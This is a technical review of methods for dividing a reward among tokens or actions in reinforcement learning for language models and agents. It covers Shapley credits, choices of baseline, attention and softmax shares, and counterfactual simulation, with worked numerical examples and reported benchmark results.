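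A filler that already makes the point also gives every mention zero credit. The policy can still learn to make the point, because a response that omits it scores 1 less than the baseline text and gets negative credit. Fillers that make the point only some of the time give partial credit. If the sampled text for each gap makes the point half the time, each mention in a two-mention response earns 0.125 with Shapley values, compared with 0.5 with blanks.

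The symmetry axiom is reasonable for dividing the proceeds of a finished project, where it shouldn't matter who joined first. But a policy writes in order, so the first mention of a point is already there when the policy chooses whether to write the second.

Any rule that divides the final score among earlier tokens after seeing the complete response can have this problem, not just Shapley values. Suppose a trainer splits a score of 1 evenly over all tokens, and the policy doubles the length of its answer without changing the score. The second half earns ½, so an even split favours continuing the answer when scores are positive. In SCAR's test on answering requests, the even split did worse than a single final reward. This bias might have contributed, but Cao and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

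### Giving every token the whole score

Weighting every choice by P + G instead of G removes the bias. The credits sum to the score R, so every token gets R as its weight. The repeated point then gains nothing, and the caveat gains its 0.1. But this is ordinary RLHF with a single score, which doesn't require computing Shapley credits.

*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a solution takes a wrong turn but still reaches the right answer, equal weights reinforce the wrong turn as much as the recovery.

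### Credit from the text so far

Order-of-writing credit is dense and avoids the bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, calculate it with an ordinary reward model. The model reads from left to right, so they apply its scoring layer at every position and give each token the change in the score:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

In the museum example, the claim gets a reward of 1.0 and the caveat 0.1, assuming the prompt alone scores 0. Otherwise, the rewards add up to the full score minus the prompt's score, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

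The reward-to-go at token t is R(x, y) − R(x, y₍<t₎), because the intermediate scores cancel. The subtracted score depends only on text before token t, so it works like a critic's estimate and leaves the expected update unchanged. With Monte Carlo reward-to-go and no discounting, errors in the reward model's scores for unfinished text therefore only add noise. Shapley credits lack this protection, and in the museum example the −0.5 assigned to a text that nobody wrote reversed the direction of training.

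Li and colleagues describe their rewards as non-Markovian and dependent on the complete sequence. But their formula uses only the text up to the token that receives the reward, so reward-to-go remains valid. They defend the method by showing that it preserves the best policy, and don't discuss whether a token's reward may depend on later tokens.

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It outperformed PPO and RLOO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Splitting the reward by attention did worse than ordinary PPO. They suggest that attention weights don't capture what raises the reward model's score. The dropped term may be another reason, since those weights also depend on the complete response.

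RED builds on RUDDER, an earlier method for games and other tasks with delayed rewards. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict at every step what the final reward will be, and uses the changes in its prediction as rewards. Picking up a key that will later open a treasure room, for example, earns a reward at once because it raises the predicted total. A correction at the end makes these rewards add up to the actual total. Out of 52 Atari games, the method learned faster than the paper's version of PPO in 32 and finished with a higher score in 29.

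The RUDDER paper also considers dividing the reward with Integrated Gradients, and notes that this method uses information from later in the sequence. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences because they regard the Integrated Gradients result as a random reward with high variance. But the later information includes the policy's own choices. In the museum example, the claim's credit is 1.0 or 1.30 depending on whether the policy adds the caveat, so treating the difference as noise hides a bias against the caveat.

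RUDDER's appendix comes closer to the problem. It defines a redistribution as "causal" if each expected reward depends only on what has happened so far, and warns that look-ahead advice, a form of reward shaping that isn't causal, can't be used directly to choose the best action. It doesn't apply this warning to Integrated Gradients, and RUDDER's experiments don't test the problem because they all use prediction differences.

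The ideal version of order-of-writing credit replaces the reward model's score for an unfinished text with the average final reward the policy would get by continuing from there. If the policy adds the museum caveat half the time, the average after the claim is 1.05. Adding the caveat then earns +0.05 and stopping earns −0.05, which gives the correct gap of 0.1.

These averages take a lot of computation because the trainer has to sample and score several continuations at each point. Hu and colleagues sample continuations only at a few points where the policy's next-token prediction is uncertain. They subtract the response's mean change in average reward from each change, then add the results to GRPO's equal weights. In mathematics tests with three models and six benchmarks, this beat GRPO in all 18 comparisons. The subtracted mean depends on later text, so the method doesn't fully avoid the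 problem. Its advantage is that it scores complete responses, without blanks.

### Hindsight in other training methods

Several other papers address this bias, though not for Shapley credits. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that subtracting an estimate based on events that the action affects generally biases the update. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, give the bias as a formula. They train agents that search for evidence, and compare each action's result with that of an alternative action. If the comparison score B depends on the chosen action as well as the history h, the expected update gains the term

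$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,B(h_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

They note that this can reverse the direction of training, so they pick the alternative that doesn't use the chosen action. Reward-to-go with Shapley credits has the same form, with the earlier credits P in place of B.

Information from the future can be used correctly, but adding up credits is not enough. Hindsight credit assignment divides a token's probability given the outcome by the probability that the policy would choose it. If good responses contain the caveat twice as often as the policy's responses overall, the ratio is 2. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) explains that this ratio is hard to estimate for text, because it requires either continuations from alternative tokens or another model that predicts tokens from outcomes.

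*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by how much the policy's prediction at that position changes once the policy can read the rest of the response and the verdict. The paper acknowledges that these weights depend on the sampled response, so the usual guarantee against bias fails and the method optimises a weighted substitute for the reward. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with one response per prompt was 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as with GRPO, which used eight. Accuracy was comparable overall, though better than GRPO's on mathematics and worse on code and a text-based household task. A biased signal can therefore still train a useful policy. But these weights are never negative, so the verdict alone determines whether a token's probability goes up or down, whereas a Shapley credit can change sign with the filler.

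## Attribution scores rescaled before they are paid out

When a trainer uses unchanged Shapley credits as rewards, the filler can alter both their size and their sign. Some training methods use attribution scores only to decide each token's share of a reward. Turning scores into shares removes some effects of the baseline but not others, and it makes the result depend on the reward model's zero point, which doesn't affect raw Shapley credits. The examples below use invented scores and ignore the drift penalty.

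### Attention weights as shares

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attention-based split that SCAR's experiments used for comparison. A reward model computes its score from the last position of the response, and the attention weights in its last layer determine how much that position draws on each of the others. The method averages these weights over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Each token receives its weight times the score R, and a parameter α mixes this with the ordinary final reward, as in SCAR, so the total is always R. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model already computes the weights.

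Attention-based attribution has no explicit baseline because it doesn't need to replace an absent token with anything. An attention weight shows where the last position gets its information, but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. By the last layer, each position also carries information from the text before it. This may be why, in an example from Cao and colleagues, the final full stop gets a large share while important earlier words get almost nothing.

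Attention weights can't be negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as R. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of a response are rewarded or penalized together if both attract attention. They suggest trying methods such as DeepLIFT, which can assign negative contributions. But DeepLIFT measures contributions against a reference input, so using it would bring back the choice of baseline.

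The reward model's zero point also affects token rewards. A token with 20% of the attention gets 0.42 if the response scores 2.1. If developers subtract 3 from every score, the same response scores −0.9 and the token gets −0.18, although the ranking of responses is unchanged. The critic can't fully correct for this because, with α = 1, subtracting 3 lowers the reward-to-go by 3 times the attention on the remaining tokens, and that attention depends on what the policy writes next.

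Three papers compare such methods on the helpfulness part of HH, using policies and reward models of the same sizes. Chan and colleagues report the average reward during training, and the other two report test rewards.

| Source | Single final reward | Even split | Attention-based split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 |
| Koo and colleagues | 5.94 | not tested | 6.24 |

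In Chan and colleagues' runs, the even split achieved most of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained policy's responses to the single-reward policy's 69% of the time, but the paper doesn't report that comparison for the even split. Cao and colleagues' results point the other way, so differences in implementation can matter as much as the choice of split. Attention made a clearer difference on film reviews, where Chan and colleagues report 8.32 for attention, 7.21 for the single reward and 6.60 for the even split.

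### Softmax on the three-word example

Koo and colleagues compute SHAP or LIME scores and turn them into shares with the softmax function:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}.$$

The method converts the words' credits into shares with a softmax, then multiplies each share by the response's score. For "I like apples", the credits are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, and their exponentials are about 1.38, 1.86 and 3.22. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives shares of 21%, 29% and 50%. With a score of 2.1, the three words receive rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. These rewards are closer together than the credits were. "Apples" had 3.7 times the credit of "I" but gets only 2.3 times the reward.

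The ratio of two shares is e raised to the difference between the two credits, so adding the same amount to every credit leaves the shares unchanged. The table applies this to the baseline changes from the original example.

| Change | Credits | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32, 0.62, 1.17 | 0.45, 0.60, 1.05 |
| The fully masked text scores 0.6 instead of 0 | 0.12, 0.42, 0.97 | 0.45, 0.60, 1.05 |
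| "Apples" among masks scores 1.5 instead of 1.2 | 0.27, 0.57, 1.27 | 0.41, 0.56, 1.13 |

Changing only the empty score shifts all three credits by the same amount, so the change cancels out in the softmax. The bonus for filling gaps also cancels out if each gap lowers the score by the same number of points. Changing the score of a partly masked text alters the differences between credits, and so changes the rewards.

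The cancellation is exact only for true Shapley values. In practice, Koo and colleagues use Owen values, which spread the effect of the empty score unevenly. Suppose "like" and "apples" form a group. "I" then comes first in half of the permitted orders, and each of the other two words comes first in a quarter. Raising the empty score to 0.6 lowers the credit of "I" by 0.3 and the credit of each other word by 0.15, so the reward for "I" falls from 0.47 to 0.41.

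Softmax also makes each word's share of the total depend on the reward model's scale. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the ranking of responses, and it would not change the shares if the trainer used the raw credits as rewards. With softmax, a multiplier above 1 makes the shares less equal, and one below 1 makes them more equal.

| Every score multiplied by | I | like | apples |
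|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| 1 | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 22% | 66% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

A trainer who rescales the scores before computing the credits therefore changes how sharply the method distinguishes between words.

Length has a similar effect. Suppose a 200-token response scores 2.1, one token has a credit of 1.0, and the other 199 share the remaining 1.1 equally. With raw credits, the important token gets almost half of the reward. With softmax, it gets 1.3%, and each of the others gets 0.5%. Softmax splits the reward almost evenly across a long response unless the credits or the reward scale are large.

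### When a harmful token gets a reward

Softmax shares are always positive, so every unit's reward has the same sign as the response's score, as with attention. Suppose a response scores 2.1 and its three units have credits of −0.5, 1.0 and 1.6. Their rewards are 0.15, 0.69 and 1.26, so the unit that lowered the score still gets a positive reward.

The result is worse when the total score is negative. If the total is −2.1 and the credits are −1.6, −1.0 and 0.5, the rescaled rewards are −0.19, −0.35 and −1.56. The one helpful unit gets the largest share of the penalty because it has the highest credit. Negative totals were probably uncommon in Koo and colleagues' experiments, where average test scores ranged from about 4.3 to 6.6. They would be more common with a reward model whose scores centre on zero.

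Softmax also changes the error in the museum example. When blanks replaced the claim and the caveat alone scored −0.5, the useful caveat had a raw credit of −0.20, which discouraged the policy from adding it. Softmax gives the caveat 18% of the score of 1.1, a reward of 0.20, so training now encourages the policy to add it. But the caveat would still receive 18%, a reward of 0.16, if it had lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.9.

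The share is the same in both cases because, with two units, the full score cancels out of the difference between their credits:

$$\phi_{\text{claim}} - \phi_{\text{caveat}} = v(\{\text{claim}\}) - v(\{\text{caveat}\}) = 1.0 - (-0.5) = 1.5.$$

The caveat's share therefore depends on the two parts' separate scores, not on whether the caveat improves the answer. Reward-to-go makes any continuation look better than stopping if the finished response has a positive score.

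### The constant term and the total

Koo and colleagues mix the softmax payments with the original reward. Using α for the weight they call w₁ and 1 − α for w₂, their formula is

$$r'_i = \alpha\, s_i R + (1-\alpha)R.$$

The equation doesn't specify which tokens receive the second term. The table shows three readings of the equation for "I like apples" with α = 0.8, the weight chosen by hand before tuning.

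| Who receives the constant term | I | like | apples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last token | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
| All tokens, in equal parts | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 2.10 |
| Every token, in full | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 2.94 |

If every token receives the constant (1 − α)R, the total reward for n tokens is αR + n(1 − α)R. With α = 0.8, a 100-token response would receive 20.8 times its score R, and the policy could raise its reward by writing more. Koo and colleagues describe the constant in their appendix as the original sparse reward, which suggests that only the last token receives it. If so, the method preserves the total reward and therefore the best policy.

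This guarantee comes from softmax, which makes any set of numbers sum to 1, so even random scores would preserve the total. LIME scores, which need not add up to the response's score, therefore preserve the total as well as Shapley values do. Koo and colleagues' proof uses the unscaled credits, so it doesn't cover the softmax version.

### Tuning the mixture

Koo and colleagues chose the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for settings that take a lot of time or compute to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. They ran 25 trials, each a short PPO run on 80 samples, and compared the average reward on held-out prompts. They then trained a policy in full with the best weights.

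They tested the method on HH and on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy for the latter. The reward columns give the reward model's average score on the test set. The win rates, corrected for length, show how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Method | HH reward | HH win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
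|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single final reward | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.64% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40% | 4.42 | 61.40% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95% | 4.46 | 53.81% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36% | 4.46 | 59.20% |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.75% | 4.37 | 60.82% |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.62% | 4.37 | 56.73% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.28% | 4.51 | 64.82% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.00% | 4.44 | 59.64% |

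On HH, untuned SHAP and LIME had slightly lower rewards than the single final reward but win rates five to six points higher. Koo and colleagues see this as a sign that their method fits less closely to the reward model's errors. On UltraFeedback, SHAP and LIME had the same reward, but SHAP's win rate was more than five points below LIME's and almost four below the single reward's. Tuning raised SHAP's win rate on both datasets but lowered LIME's on UltraFeedback. Mixing all three signals did worse than mixing only SHAP and LIME, which Koo and colleagues attribute to having too few trials for so many weights.

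These results suggest that the choice of attribution method can affect the trained policy, but the table doesn't give the variation between training runs, so gaps of a few points may be noise. The results provide no evidence about baselines, because Koo and colleagues never changed the mask and their search tuned only the weights. SHAP and LIME both score masked copies of the response and differ mainly in how they weight those copies.

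In the printed sample response, almost all versions still gave a large reward to the last token. The researchers suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score there. Masking the last token changes the input at that position, so the filler could have an unusually large effect on the token's credit.

### Paying by the size of the influence

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), estimates how much a step's score would change if a "null" token replaced one of its tokens. With e_i for the vector that represents token i and e_∅ for the null token's vector, the influence is

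$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

This is a leave-one-out credit, with the null token as the filler. The exact calculation needs a separate score for each token. The gradient estimates the credit for every token in one backward pass, but it treats the score as linear between the two vectors, which may be far apart.

P2T ignores the sign of the influence. For a step with score R_s, token i receives

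$$r_i = R_s + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\,R_s,$$

with η = 0.5 by default. Every token gets the full step score plus a share of a bonus worth half that score. Over a step of m tokens, the rewards total (m + η)R_s, so P2T does not preserve the total. In the version of the paper in the CVPR 2026 proceedings, Wu and colleagues state that the token rewards sum exactly to the original reward, but their formula there also gives every token the full score plus a share. The October 2026 revision drops the statement. P2T adds each reward to the same token's GRPO advantage and doesn't sum the rewards of later tokens, so length doesn't accumulate reward as it would with reward-to-go.

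The revision also tests a signed rule, which gives more reward to tokens that raised the step's score and less to tokens that lowered it. The conference version uses softmax. The next table applies all three rules to two invented steps, with η = 0.5.

| Step score | Token's influence | Magnitude | Signed | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.6 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| +1 | +0.3 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
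| +1 | −0.3 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| −1 | −0.6 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.10 |
| −1 | −0.3 | −1.13 | −1.13 | −1.14 |
| −1 | +0.3 | −1.13 | −0.88 | −1.26 |

Only the signed rule gives the harmful token in the good step less than the step score, and only that rule reduces the penalty for the helpful token in the bad step. Softmax gives that helpful token the largest penalty. The magnitude rule treats helpful and harmful tokens alike if their influence is the same size.

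Wu and colleagues found that the magnitude rule trained the best policy, although one might have expected the signed rule to do so. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO alone reached 48.0%. Giving every token its step's score raised this to 50.6%, the signed rule to 52.6%, and the magnitude rule to 53.8%.

The suggested explanation is that positive and negative terms are generally imbalanced within a step. Under the magnitude rule, the bonuses in a step always add up to ηR_s. Under the signed rule, two steps with the same score can receive different totals, anywhere from −η|R_s| to +η|R_s|, depending on the balance of positive and negative terms. Errors in the sign could also contribute. If a token's true influence is close to zero, a small error in the estimate or a different null token can flip its sign. The signed rule then gives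 a small penalty instead of a small bonus, while the bonus under the magnitude rule hardly changes.

However, it is unclear from the published numbers whether discarding the sign caused the improvement. The conference version reports the same two numbers, 52.6 and 53.8, for a different comparison, between the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients. Both versions also report 53.8 for the full method, although one describes it as using softmax and the other as using magnitudes.

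### Policies trained with different null tokens

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy with each version of the filler, using the same model and benchmarks, so P2T provides unusually direct evidence on baselines.

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all token vectors in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4% |
| Token that ends a conversational turn | 50.3% |
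| No redistribution within steps | 50.6% |

The best and worst fillers differ by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points that redistribution adds with the best filler. Redistribution brings no benefit with the end-of-turn token.

Dividing by the total influence doesn't remove the filler's effect. Under the gradient estimate, switching from null token a to null token b changes the influence of token i by

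$$\nabla_{e_i}R(E)^{\top}(e_a - e_b).$$

The gradient differs from token to token, so some influences rise while others fall, and the shares change.

Wu and colleagues explain the results by how neutral each filler is. The end-of-turn token signals that a response is complete, which is relevant to what the process reward model judges. The zeros and the vocabulary average carry no such signal, but the model never received them as inputs in training. The padding token in this model also marks the end of a document. Wu and colleagues describe padding tokens as having no practical meaning in the conference version, but in the revision they acknowledge this second role and argue only that the token almost never occurs inside a solution.

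The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences between the vectors, such as their distance from ordinary words. The paper reports one number per filler and doesn't report variation between training runs, so the order of the middle two is uncertain. The four numbers are also identical in both versions of the paper, even though the formula changed. Still, both versions match them to the same four fillers, which makes this result more secure than the one about signs.

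### A related signal whose sign misled training

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) found stronger evidence against trusting signs, using a different kind of token score. For 400 solutions from each policy they studied, they measured how each token's probability changed when they added a statement to the prompt that the solution was correct, or that it was wrong, compared with the prompt without a verdict. If the changes reflected a token's contribution to a right answer, the two verdicts should change its probability in opposite directions. Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both verdicts, 91–96% changed in the same direction. The large changes were mostly in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", and rarely in numbers or operators.

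They then trained policies with the correct answer as the extra information. For tokens with large shifts, the sign of the shift replaced the sign of GRPO's advantage. This reversed the training signal for only about 1.5–5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates. The policies repeated words such as "the" and "but" until they hit the length limit.

He and colleagues had more success using only the size of the shifts, and used it in the opposite way to P2T. They reduced the weight of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20% and rescaled the rest to keep the average weight the same. The trained policies beat GRPO on all five mathematics benchmarks with both models tested. Raising the weight of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less, while reductions of up to 50% or 100% made training collapse.

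P2T measures a token's effect on a reward, and He and colleagues measure a verdict's effect on a token, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a trainer can't assume that a token with a large score should get more of the reward, even after discarding the score's sign where it is unreliable.

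## Replacing an action with what another policy would have done

An agent playing a game or using software tools has to do something at every step, so a trainer who wants to credit one of its actions can't replace that action with a blank, as they could with a word. The natural replacement is an action that some policy would have taken at that point, which makes that policy the baseline. The trainer also has to decide what happens to the later actions, since they may make no sense once an earlier one has changed.

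Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give an example of what goes wrong if the agent can't respond to the change. They divide an agent's expected return among its inputs. In a small grid where the best move is always north, hiding the agent's row number doesn't change what an optimal agent does. But if the Shapley values are computed from a table of expected returns, without having the agent act with its row number hidden, the row number gets a credit of −0.5 in one square. That is the return from that row, 8, minus the average over all squares, 8.5.

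### Simulating the run again

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, do let the agent respond. They start from a finished run and choose a set S of actions to keep. A simulator then reruns it from the beginning, and at each step compares the state (everything the policy's choice depends on) with the state in the original run.

| Is the action in S? | Is the state the same as before? | Who chooses the action |
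|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nobody: the simulator repeats the original action |
| Yes | No | The current policy |
| No | Either | The baseline policy |

If the state and the action both match the original run, the simulator reuses the original reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones. The average total reward over these simulations is v(S), and the Shapley formula turns the values of v(S) into credits. The credits sum to the original run's total reward minus the average total reward when the baseline policy makes every choice.

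The second row of the table shows the main difference from methods that blank out words. When SCAR blanks out a claim, it keeps the caveat that follows, and the reward model scores the odd text that results. With the method in this section, another policy's claim replaces the original, and the current policy would write something new to follow it.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim describe three baseline policies. A uniform random policy measures how much better an action was than random behaviour. A fixed reference policy measures the improvement over that policy. The current policy shows whether the action mattered compared with what the policy usually does. They use the current policy as the baseline in all their training runs.

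They show the effect of this choice in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best run takes 13 steps. With a random baseline, these steps get nearly equal credit because every one has to be right, but the credit tapers off after the door opens because a random agent near the goal sometimes reaches it by chance. The other baseline walks the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. It already makes the right moves after the door, so those moves get almost no credit. The total is split equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the moves in the first room that this baseline can't reproduce.

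The run and its reward are the same in both cases. Li, Lee and Bareinboim computed these credits but did not train a policy on either version. A policy could still learn the last moves despite their near-zero credit, because a worse move there would get negative credit.

### Testing the guarantee on two steps

According to Li, Lee and Bareinboim, the choice of baseline should not affect the expected update at all. With Y for the run's total reward, their lemma says that for any baseline policy

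$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \phi_t\,\nabla\log\pi(x_t\mid s_t)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[Y\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(x_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

On the left, each action's own credit is its weight. The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient.

The proof begins with efficiency. The credits sum to Y minus the reward of a run in which the baseline chose everything, and that second reward doesn't depend on which actions the policy took. It therefore contributes nothing to the expected update. A remark after the lemma makes the same argument for the case where the current policy is the baseline. All of this is correct, but it proves a different equation:

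$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_t \phi_t\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(x_t\mid s_t)\Bigr)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[Y\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(x_t\mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

In this equation, each action's weight is the sum of all the credits. Deriving the lemma from it requires dropping the terms that pair one action's credit with another action's probability. Those terms can be nonzero, because an action can change the credits of earlier actions, as the museum caveat did.

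A two-step game is enough to check this. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and gets a reward of 1 only if it chooses 1 both times. The state at the second step includes the first choice. The current policy picks each number half the time and is also the baseline.

| Original choices | v(∅) | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Both kept | First credit | Second credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
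| 1, then 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0, then either | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The 0.25 in the last row, for keeping only the second choice, comes from the resampling rule. Half the time, the baseline changes the first choice to 1. This changes the state, so the policy makes the second choice again and picks 1 in half of those cases.

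On average, choosing 1 first raises that action's credit from −0.25 to 0.25. The difference of 0.5 equals what the choice adds to the expected reward. After a first 1, choosing 1 again raises the second action's credit from −0.375 to 0.375, a difference of 0.75, but the choice adds 1 to the expected reward. The lemma therefore fails at the second step, where the update is in the right direction but a quarter too small.

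The missing quarter comes from simulations in which the baseline changed the first choice and the policy then discarded the original second one. The loss grows with the number of earlier choices. In text, the state includes every earlier token, and if the baseline repeats each earlier choice with probability p, a choice with k others before it gets its true effect multiplied by

$$\frac{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^k}{k+1}.$$

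With p = 0.5, the factor is about 0.2 for the tenth choice and 0.02 for the hundredth. Adding the later credits, as reward-to-go does, makes no difference on average, because those credits average zero in every state with this baseline. Each choice still gets a signal in the right direction. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its choices, so an update that improves early tokens and harms late ones could score higher than it should.

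This is still much safer than using blanks. In the museum example, the caveat came last and added 0.1 to the score. The rule would keep the caveat only when the new claim matched the old one, so the signal in its favour would be between 0.05 and 0.1 and could not turn negative.

### Fixed baseline policies

A fixed baseline policy can also push the update in the wrong direction. Suppose a policy can try a hard method, which it completes correctly 80% of the time, or guess, which is right 50% of the time. The weaker baseline policy completes the hard method correctly only 10% of the time. The paper's rule calculates the first choice's own credit by averaging the success rates of the policy and the baseline after that choice. The hard method therefore gets (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45, against 0.5 for guessing, so the update favours guessing.

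Reward-to-go corrects this for the first choice, since it includes all the credits, but it doesn't always correct it for choices in the middle. For example, if the baseline would never have made the first of three choices, the signal for an option at the second choice is two thirds of its advantage when the policy finishes the run, minus one sixth of its advantage when the baseline does. If those advantages are 0.1 and 0.6, the signal is about −0.03, so training discourages an option that helps the policy because it would have helped the baseline more.

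The next table gives the results for text, or any other setting where the state includes all earlier choices.

| Weight on each action | Baseline is the current policy | Baseline is a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all credits | Correct | Correct |
| Credits from that action onward | Right direction, but too small after the first action | Correct for the first action, can reverse for a middle one |
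| The action's own credit | Right direction, but too small after the first action | Can reverse |

The proof covers only the first row, which doesn't require Shapley values. A trainer can get the same weight by subtracting the reward of one baseline run from the reward of the original run.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim also state that the policy with the highest average total credit has the highest average reward. That is true for a fixed baseline, whose average reward is a constant. If the baseline is always the current policy, the average total credit is the policy's average reward minus itself, which is zero for every policy. The proof treats the baseline's average reward as having no gradient, but that average changes whenever the policy does. In practice, the training code computes the credits first and treats them as fixed numbers during the update, so the policy can still improve. But a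 trainer couldn't use the average total credit to track progress.

### Results with the current policy as the baseline

Li, Lee and Bareinboim's training method, φ-PPO, uses the credits as rewards in PPO and replays the parts of runs where credits were large.

The SkillLuck test has 100 steps. The first action selects a branch. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward. All other actions are irrelevant. A good agent should choose skill, and a good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch. Over 50 training runs per setting, several comparison methods matched or beat φ-PPO when the rewards had no added noise. With noise of standard deviation 3 at every step, φ-PPO had the highest success rate, and ordinary PPO failed.

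In a related but noisier test, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, φ-PPO succeeded in every run. Ordinary PPO succeeded in about 5% of runs, and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in about 58%. φ-PPO needed a quarter as many runs as PPO, but it simulated a second run for each real one, so it used half as many simulated steps.

This is because the original and simulated runs share much of their noise, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. One of the paper's examples assumes more shared noise than the rule allows. In it, the reward is the action, which is 0 or 1, plus 100 times a coin flip. Li, Lee and Bareinboim give the action an effect of exactly 1, which requires the same coin flip for both actions. But their simulator draws a new reward whenever the action changes, so it would flip the coin again, and a single comparison could be wrong by 100.

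The Combinatorial Lock tests delayed reward over chains of 5 to 25 steps. At each step, the agent can make the correct move, which gives no reward until the end, or take a shortcut that ends the run with slightly less than half the final reward. Every method began with one successful run in memory. Only φ-PPO with replay kept working beyond 10 steps, and all the comparison methods had collapsed by 15. φ-PPO used 16 simulations per run and had no advantage in the total amount of simulation. It also got worse on long chains, because replacing random moves nearly always breaks the correct sequence, so most simulations get no reward. The same problem makes late credits too small in the two-step game.

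These tests show that credits computed with a policy baseline can help when rewards are noisy or late. They can't show how much the choice of baseline policy matters, because they all used the same one.

*SAVOIR* (2026) comes closer to a test of the value function. It trains language models for social conversations and credits each utterance by applying the Shapley formula to scores from simulated continuations. On the harder part of the SOTOPIA benchmark, the full method improved the goal score by 7.5% over credits assigned by a language model. The improvement was 3.1% when the simulated scores were used without the formula, and 4.2% when the formula was applied to the final outcome instead of the simulations.

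The last variant is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it gives every non-empty set of utterances the same score, so the Shapley formula gives all utterances equal credit. The 4.2% may therefore mean that splitting credit equally worked better than using the language model's judgements. The comparison with the full method is still evidence that changing v(S) changes the trained policy.

### A failure that needs two bad steps

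As in the two-step game, a real agent's failure may need two mistakes. For example, an agent looks up the wrong order and then skips the confirmation that would have revealed the mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) estimates how much blame each step deserves by replacing the step with a new action from the same policy, running the agent forward and measuring how often it still fails.

If we hold the second step bad and fix the first, the failure disappears, so the first step seems fully responsible. The same is true of the second step, so the two effects sum to about 2. If we instead let the other step vary, it usually goes right, and the failure rarely happens whether or not we fix the step we are testing. The effects then sum to about 0. The Shapley value averages the two cases and gives each step 0.5.

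These figures apply when mistakes almost never happen. Shah tested the method on a simulated agent for which the correct total was 0.91, which corresponds to a policy that gets each step wrong 30% of the time (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). The formula then gives each step 0.455, and Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The table gives the alternatives for the same agent.

| How the other step is treated | First step | Second step | Sum |
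|---|---|---|---|
| Held bad | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Drawn again from the policy | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Shapley average | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |
| First step drawn again while crediting nothing later, second credited with the first held bad | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

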